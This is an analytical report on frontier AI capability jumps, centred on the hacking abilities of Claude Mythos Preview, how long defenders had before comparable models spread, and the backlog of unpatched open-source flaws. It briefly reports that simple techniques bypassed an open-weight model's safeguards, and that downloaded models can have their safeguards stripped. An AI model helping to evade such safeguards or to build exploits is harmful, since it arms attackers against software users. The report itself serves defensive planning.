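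Gradual deployment also has the drawback that everyone, including attackers, gets new capabilities sooner. On average, the public frontier trails the private one by three months if releases come every six months and by two weeks if they come monthly, a difference of about two and a half months.

A developer could avoid this by releasing a model every month but holding each one for two and a half months before release. In the simple model, steps would shrink from 7.5 points to 1.25, and capabilities would reach the public no sooner on average than with six-monthly releases. The developer could use the wait for testing and for giving defenders early access. But its newest public model would always be at least two and a half months old, in a market where the typical leader has stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Few companies would accept that unless their rivals agreed to do the same.

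## How to tell whether a new model is a capability jump

A capability jump is a gain clearly larger than the earlier trend predicts. The most useful measure of its size is how many months earlier the model arrived than the trend predicted. "Seven months early" means the same on any index, whereas a gain of five points on one index can't be compared directly with 20 percentage points on another. A security team can also see from the number of months how much of its expected preparation time it has lost.

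The research group AI Impacts measured older technologies in the same way. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would suggest, measured in years of progress at the previous rate. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure that had been rising by 2 a year stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group called discontinuities of at least ten years substantial and those of at least 100 years large.

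The study examined 38 trends and found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of them. Among the largest were the Eiffel Tower, about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in structure height, and nuclear weapons, about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers chose technologies that looked likely to have jumped, so the share of trends with discontinuities overstates how common jumps are. They found no jump of more than ten years in either of their AI cases, which were chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI.

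AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is too coarse for frontier models. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the entire rise from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 equals less than four years of progress. A jump equal to several months of progress would fall below the threshold, but it matters to defenders who need weeks or months to respond.

### From a score to months ahead

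The calculation needs a measure on which scores have risen fairly steadily and still have room to rise. The analyst fits a trend to earlier models only, because including the new one would pull the line towards it. The new model's distance above the line then converts into time:

months ahead = 12 × (score − trend score on the release date) / annual gain

For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about 5.1 months ahead. A hypothetical error of up to two points in either direction in its score would put the lead anywhere from 3.4 to 6.9 months, even if the slope were known exactly.

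One reasonable test for "clearly larger" is that the whole 90% interval lies above zero. A model exactly on trend would still pass by luck about one time in twenty. Seventeen models held the ECI lead between early 2024 and June 2026, so testing them all would be expected to produce roughly one false jump. A gap found by searching through many scores is therefore weaker evidence than one that confirms a specific claim.

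The result also depends on which earlier trend the analyst uses. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 was a year ahead of the older ECI trend of 8 points a year, but less than four months ahead of the newer trend of 15 points a year. Reasoning models like o1 helped make the newer trend steeper, so using it as the baseline hides some of the jump. AI Impacts' rule was to accept a faster trend only after two surprising results in a row.

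The choice of date can also move the estimate by three and a half months, because Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a model of the same class. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May, dates Mythos Preview by its announcement but other models by general availability, and acknowledges that this may overstate the model's lead. Analysts should date every model on a chart the same way, by first internal use to study the private frontier or by public release to study the public one.

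### Epoch AI's cyber index

Mythos Preview is a good test case because Anthropic claimed a leap in two skills, finding software flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, using a modified version of the ECI method. The benchmarks included practice break-ins, simulated company networks and collections of real flaws. Most measured exploit development (turning a flaw into a working attack), and only one, from Microsoft, was purely about defence.

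The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models pass the test because their intervals are entirely above zero. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its results on two new exploit benchmarks (ExploitBench and ExploitGym), the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and a test Anthropic built itself.

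Many people had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal, and Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Some testers had used a version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The April version was much stronger. Several of the first comparisons also relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

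A benchmark can be saturated well below 100%, because some of its tasks may be impossible. ExploitGym estimated that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws allowed the kind of attack it required, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Epoch's results did not depend on the exact ceiling, as long as it was at least 50%.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for this skill, and the nearest substitute was an internal Anthropic test that also involved some exploitation. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases on that test, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Companies disclosed a far larger number of serious flaws after April, but Anthropic had just given its partners free credits to look for them, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than better tools.

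Older tools were already good at finding security flaws. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched better than earlier tools. Mozilla was more impressed and rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw.

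Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding software flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could still save defenders a lot of work. A direct test would be to give old and new models the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each finds.

### The case that Mythos Preview was close to trend

*How good is Mythos?* pooled the cyber results that were public in May and estimated that Mythos Preview was just 0.75 months ahead, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end of the range. It put GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months. The analysis used tests from the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft, along with the CyberGym benchmark, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

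One of the institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Later evidence weakened this case. Microsoft had tested the early version. Epoch AI also suspects that CyberGym is close to saturation, so an on-trend score on it can't rule out a large gain. When the institute tested the April version on a harder simulated network, the model completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

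The analysis's better point is that GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token than Mythos Preview, so at a fixed price it might have matched or beaten Mythos Preview on some of these tests. As the price of a capability falls, more attackers can afford to use it, and a chart of best scores doesn't show this.

The sceptics were probably right about general capability. *How good is Mythos?* estimated Mythos's ECI at 160 to 162, depending on the benchmarks. Epoch AI later scored Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, at 161.0. Anthropic's index showed a much larger lead, but its chart included only Anthropic's models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have just caught up, so a jump for Anthropic need not have been a jump for the frontier.

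| Measure of Mythos Preview | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index, April version | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| Pooled cyber tests, *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 | up to 2.6 |
| Estimated ECI, *How good is Mythos?* | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same with newer benchmarks | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic models only | 5 to 7 | not given |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 10 | not given |

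Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified is the largest figure in the table and the least trustworthy. OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's problems were faulty, so a model should score no more than about 84% without memorization, cheating or luck. Mythos Preview was a jump in exploit development, but probably not in general capability and possibly not in finding software flaws.

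### Why steady improvement can look sudden

A model has to get every step right to finish a 32-step attack. If it completes each step independently with probability p, it finishes the attack with probability p³², so a small increase in p greatly increases its chance of finishing.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 |
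| 98% | 52% | 34 |
| 99.5% | 85% | 138 |

A tester who looks only at completed attacks would see a model go from almost certain failure to better-than-even success when its reliability on individual steps has risen by 8 percentage points. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly found that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

The formula simplifies real attempts. An agent can notice a mistake and try again, which makes long tasks easier than the formula suggests, or it can get stuck on a step it can't do. The formula also implies that a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Todd gives 14 hours at 50% and 1 hour at 80% for Opus 4.6, a ratio of 14 to 1, so some tasks of a given length must be far harder for the model than others.

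The sudden change in completed attacks still matters, because a company whose network is breached suffers the same harm even if the attacker's reliability per step improved gradually. But analysts can monitor that gradual improvement before the first complete success.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had already argued over this problem in training language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic such as three-digit addition, and accuracy rose sharply once the model reached 13 billion parameters. The paper collected dozens of such cases.

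In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in reply that the scoring rules produced most of the sudden rises. The arithmetic test gave no credit unless the whole answer was right. When they instead measured how far GPT-3's answers were from the correct ones, performance improved smoothly with model size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

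Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. The two sides disagreed more about which score matters than about the data, and the answer depends on the purpose. Partial credit is better for predicting what the next model will do, while all-or-nothing scoring is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous now, since an exploit that almost works does no damage.

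Later research showed that scoring explains only part of the effect. In 2024, Du and colleagues found that even with smoother scores, performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the model's average error in predicting text fell below a threshold. The same year, Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This method gives some warning, but a developer may increase compute by more than four times between generations.

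### One jump or a faster trend

A one-off jump and the start of a faster trend look the same on release day. After a one-off jump, later models stay a fixed number of months ahead of the old trend. If progress has doubled in speed, their lead over the old trend grows by 12 months every year. Defenders can recover from a single jump, but they have to work faster permanently to keep up with a faster trend.

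Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of progress. It judged each curve by how well it predicted the following six months, rather than by how well it matched the past. Three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for older models and reasoning models fit those three best. The shift to reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

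The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on training models for such restricted conditions, which may explain the difference. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared. Progress was still fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks that models could handle doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI cautions that the other three measures cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

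Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that transfer to longer and longer tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He thought the first two were the most plausible. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back near the old trend line, which is consistent with a one-off jump. But Opus 4.7 came too soon to test whether Mythos Preview would speed up the development of later models.

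By November, METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reviewed data on released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

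The estimate depends on METR's method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. dprkay (2026) replotted the public chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data. A jump and a faster trend together seem more likely than either alone, at least at Anthropic.

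### What time horizons add

METR's time horizons express progress in hours of human work, a more familiar unit than index points. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

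That doubling time is not directly comparable with older ones. In January, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. The change also raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, about as much as the frontier advances in eight weeks at the new rate. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which would look like a slowdown from 89 if both figures were based on the same tasks.

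Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor is also harder at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that made the easier increase could have looked like a jump on METR's chart when its underlying ability had improved only a little.

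The individual horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all models equally would mostly cancel out when comparing one model with the next. It matters more for judging whether a model can do a day's work.

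Models are weaker at work without a clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness gives little reassurance about cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually check whether an exploit worked.

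### What could have been forecast

Extending a straight line through earlier ECI scores would have predicted Mythos Preview's general capability to within about two months. METR staff also predicted time horizons reasonably well. In an informal poll, they gave on average a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. The November result was 27 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

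The same method applied to Epoch AI's cyber index would have been seven months late. A forecaster could have widened the forecast to allow for jumps, but there is little past evidence of how often they happen. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the arguments for very fast progress that year, which had suggested that horizons might reach 8 hours by then as developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. He concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps, despite more compute and a plausible reason to expect them.

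Longer forecasts depend heavily on which curve is used. Epoch AI found several accelerating curves that predicted the next six months about equally well, but some of them implied very different results for later years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI keeps speeding up AI research, the acceleration could compound extremely rapidly. A straight line fitted to past scores would then predict too little. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from benchmarks predict too much. He finds that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data on real research work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Both could be right, since benchmark scores can accelerate while performance on messy work improves more slowly.

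Partial results would have helped predict particular cyber skills. Once Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of 32 steps, it was reasonable to expect one of the next few models to complete all 32, even though no model had yet done so. Defenders could have seen from the step count that a change was close, but not when it would come.

Developers can forecast some things much better than outsiders can. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final text-prediction error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. But OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. A cyber skill that depends on completing many steps is likely to be one of them.

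Even a direct test before release can miss a jump if the model is still improving. Testers who saw the early version of Mythos Preview could reasonably have reported that it was about as good as GPT-5.5. They would have needed the April version to see most of its lead, and only Anthropic could decide when they got that version.

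## How much time a release leaves for defence

Premise 4 compares how long attackers wait for a new capability with how long defenders need to prepare for it. After Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, roughly five to eight months passed before the public could download a comparable model. Large software companies repaired a great deal in that time. By November, however, open-source projects, many run by volunteers, had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

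### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. The buffer is temporary because a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once it exists. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

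Toner offers this as an alternative to indefinitely preventing dangerous models from spreading. She compares that policy to nuclear arms control in an imaginary world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She does support temporary delays, which lengthen the buffer by postponing its end. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start work before the capability is fully developed.

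*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why defenders have any time to prepare before a capability spreads. As training becomes more efficient, more developers can reach a given level of capability (the access effect), while the largest developers use the same gains to reach a higher level (the performance effect). New dangers therefore tend to appear first at the companies that spend most on compute, and only those companies can warn everyone else.

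Toner thinks defenders can partly make up for the lack of a buffer by always using a newer model than the attackers have. But a better model protects a hospital only after somebody has built it into the hospital's security software or used it to repair the hospital's systems, and both take time.

Giving defenders access first is a way to start that work early. It succeeds if

time to find + time to verify + time to fix + time to install < time until attackers have the capability

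The software industry's usual timetable gives a sense of how long it takes to fix a flaw. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, finders then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. At that pace, a flaw reported on the first day would be closed on most systems after about 59 days. If nobody verifies the flaw for four months, the total is about six months.

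### How long attackers waited for Mythos-level hacking

Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview gives this timeline:

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 April | Restricted release to Anthropic's partners |
| 56 | 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |
| 63 | 9 June | Public release of Claude Fable 5, with cyber safeguards |
| 80 | 26 June | OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol |
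| 93 | 9 July | General release of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 129 | 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and delays its weights by two weeks |
| 208 to 237 | November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The 63 days to Fable 5 understate the buffer for cyber defence, because an attacker gained little from Fable without first defeating its safeguards.

GPT-5.6 Sol ended Anthropic's position as the only supplier. On CyberGym, which tests finding and verifying flaws, Sol scored 83.6% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to figures from the Chinese developer Z.ai relayed by KrASIA. That test is close to saturated, so similar scores are weak evidence of equal ability. On ExploitBench, which tests building attacks, OpenAI reported 78.5% for Sol and Z.ai reported 78.0% for Mythos 5. The two companies may have run the test differently, and some of the flaws may have been in Sol's training data.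 On this evidence, OpenAI had probably caught up by day 93, though Sol also had safeguards that attackers still had to get past.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was different because anyone could download it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Two weeks after the announcement would be day 143. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so they offer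 limited protection.

Fasano and colleagues wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". That claim was premature for exploit development. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well below Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, in a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

The stronger match came in the autumn, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated company networks with better security than its older ones. The model refused none of the tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) adds that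 each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

The buffer therefore lasted about five months if GLM-5.3 ended it and seven to eight months if Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Some attackers may have waited less. A group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, and a state could have its own capable model that no outsider has tested.

Defenders also started at different times. Anthropic's first partners had the whole period, and some had begun weeks before April. An organisation that joined on 2 June had 87 days until the expected release of GLM-5.3's weights. Most other defenders never had access to the restricted model.

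### How far open-weight models trail

A follower lag is easy to misread because researchers measure it retrospectively. They test an open-weight model, find the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between their release dates. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held.

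In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used the same method to produce Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, with GLM-5.3 as the open model and an index of cyber benchmarks as the test. The two estimates overlap, though AISI used its own tests and Epoch AI used many published ones. Both are longer than Epoch AI's four months for general capability, so a security team that plans from the general figure will underestimate the time it has by a month or two, which is a fairly safe mistake.

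The backward method shows how old a capability was when an open-weight model reached it. It can't show how long today's best closed model will stay unmatched. If progress were perfectly steady, the two periods would be equal. After a capability jump they should differ, because followers who stay on the old trend have to make up the jump as well:

expected wait = usual lag + months the new model is ahead of trend

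Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in cyber capability. With the usual lag of 4 to 7 months, followers should have needed 11 to 14 months to match it, reaching its level between March and June 2027. If AISI's three networks are a fair test, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which was modestly stronger than the Preview, in November 2026. Moonshot had improved quickly, as its earlier Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on exploit development in a joint AISI and CAISI test described by The Decoder.

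This is one case, but it suggests a jump doesn't give defenders much extra time. Followers may speed up once they know a capability is possible, or learn from the outputs of the leader's model after it goes on sale.

The lags also start from a closed model's release date, so they leave out the time the company used it internally, which was 42 days for Mythos Preview. A developer that warned defenders when internal use began could add that time to the buffer without delaying anyone's access.

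### What the first partners found and fixed

About 50 organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month or so, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

The standard public catalogue of known software flaws, whose entries are called CVEs, shows the same surge. Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations reached 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the same organisations disclosed around 1,500 in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. However much of the increase came from extra searching, people still have to make and install the repairs.

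Large companies have coped with the volume fairly well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Palo Alto Networks included over five times its usual number of patches in one release. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), Microsoft's July update covered a record 622 vulnerabilities, and the previous record, set a month earlier, was 206. These companies own their code, pay their engineers and can send updates directly to customers.

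Outsiders cannot tell what share of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may repair their own software quietly, and that Anthropic's public records cover only open-source projects. The well-known figures on the huge repair backlog therefore cover only open-source software.

### The open-source backlog

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and which much commercial software depends on. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the state of this work on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals on 2 November. The 164 days between these dates are enough to estimate the pace of each stage of the work.

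| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |

Anthropic reported flaws six to seven times as fast as maintainers fixed them. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 3.2 patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to fix these, even if Anthropic reported no more.

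That calculation probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, and some of them will be false alarms. Others are duplicates or too minor to be worth fixing. The reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but they count a bug as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Maintainers also rate bugs as less severe than Claude does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings scored by both as high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories.

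Garrity, who works for the vulnerability research firm VulnCheck, is also the source of a widely repeated September statistic that only about a tenth of the flaws had been disclosed and under 1% fixed. Out of 26,153 findings, he counted 2,736 entries in Anthropic's public ledger and 202 fixes. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, or 1.6%, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Either way, the share fixed was tiny, mainly because nobody had yet checked most of the findings.

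The share of flaws patched was low even among the serious ones. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%, though many of the reports were only weeks old. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Companies used Anthropic's tools with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks that spring. Premise 4 is therefore much closer to the truth for volunteer maintainers than for companies with their own security engineers. But companies also depend on the volunteers' code, so patching their own code quickly only partly protects them.

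### Why faster discovery doesn't shorten the queue

Suppose an AI model finds 100 possible flaws a week, reviewers can check 20, and maintainers can fix 5. After ten weeks, the maintainers have fixed 50 and 800 are waiting for review. If the model were twice as fast, the maintainers would still have fixed 50, but 1,800 would be waiting for review. Hiring enough people to double the rate of review would move part of this backlog to the maintainers, but the number fixed would stay at 50 unless repair capacity also increased.

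Better discovery can still help if it changes which flaws get fixed first. A model that picks out the five most dangerous flaws each week makes each repair more valuable, and judging severity well was one of Mythos Preview's more likely strengths. A model that also writes and tests patches speeds up the slowest stage, though a maintainer still has to check that each patch breaks nothing.

Anthropic has tried to remove the queue for human review of possible vulnerabilities. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that the company had found over 29,000 candidates and reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic's new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports straight to projects that sign up, without a human check first (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026).

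This gets reports out sooner but leaves maintainers to check them. Maintainers of the data-transfer program curl decided that 19 of its 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl had already gone through many AI scans, so other projects may benefit more from the service. VulnCheck also found that duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Long queues make duplicates more likely because they give others time to find the same flaw.

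A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and an attacker can compare the old code with the new to learn what was wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 produced its Firefox exploits this way, working from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A project that fixes flaws quickly but ships updates slowly can therefore make its users less safe for a while.

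### Attacks have not surged so far

The data through the autumn of 2026 showed no wave of attacks, which one would expect if defenders had run out of time. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI help. Attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said in August that the number of exploited vulnerabilities wasn't growing year over year, despite the rise in disclosures. By VulnCheck's November count, attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. The security vendor Brinqa also saw record numbers of vulnerabilities discovered in September, while exploitation stayed flat.

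This is good evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. Garrity has also argued that the danger was exaggerated from the start. But most of the data comes from the period when Mythos-level hacking was still restricted, so we can't infer from it what happens once attackers have that capability. We would see a quiet spring whether the restricted release had worked or the model had never been very dangerous.

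Counting attacks on the flaws that defenders found also leaves out attacks on any others. Defenders report the flaws they find so that they can be closed, but an attacker with a strong model would look for flaws that nobody has reported, and victims may not notice such an attack for months.

One figure that worsened was the average time from a vulnerability's publication to its exploitation, which fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. CyberScoop doesn't attribute this to AI, and a few old flaws can shift an average. Still, a company that takes three months to install updates now takes longer than the average time to exploitation, which it didn't in 2025.

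The first half of 2027 will be a better test, because by then attackers will have had GLM-5.3 for months and Kimi K3.1 Pro since November. If exploitation remains flat, the case for restricting models like Mythos Preview will look much weaker.

### What regulators, banks and governments did

Financial authorities began reacting to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, when American authorities met bank executives. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting with major lenders the next day. India's finance minister met banks and officials on 23 April to discuss the threat, and a day later participants in a meeting at Japan's Financial Services Agency agreed to set up a working group. Australia's banking regulator held several meetings with banks, and the Bank of England put the model on the agenda of a group in which authorities and financial firms plan for disruption.

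Banks had reason to act early because they hold money, run old software and depend on one another's systems. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account.

Governments mostly issued warnings and tested models. In April, two British ministers published an open letter to businesses about AI cyber risks, according to an article reposted on longform.social. In May, 32 US House members from both parties wrote to the national cyber director's office about revisiting federal cybersecurity policy. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the date Z.ai had set for releasing the weights. That was too late to give defenders advance notice, though the assessment could still help them judge how serious the problem was.

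Help for industrial systems also came late. On 8 October, day 184, Anthropic launched a programme with 11 security firms to bring Claude to defenders of industrial equipment. Some power and water operators had been able to use Mythos since June. But such equipment is hard to take offline for updates, so its operators needed to start sooner than ordinary offices.

Meetings are a reasonable first step and cost very little, but they don't repair software. The public accounts of these meetings include little about deadlines, extra staff or spending.

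### Planning for a capability that arrives early

A security team can't know when attackers will get a particular capability, but it can decide in advance what will prompt it to act. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as advance notice, and the team can use it that way in its planning.

| Trigger | Working assumption | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A developer restricts a model because of its cyber capability | Attackers could match it in four months | Call in reserve staff and list every system exposed to the internet |
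| An open-weight developer announces a similar model | Attackers will have it within weeks | Finish the oldest serious repairs and shorten patch testing |
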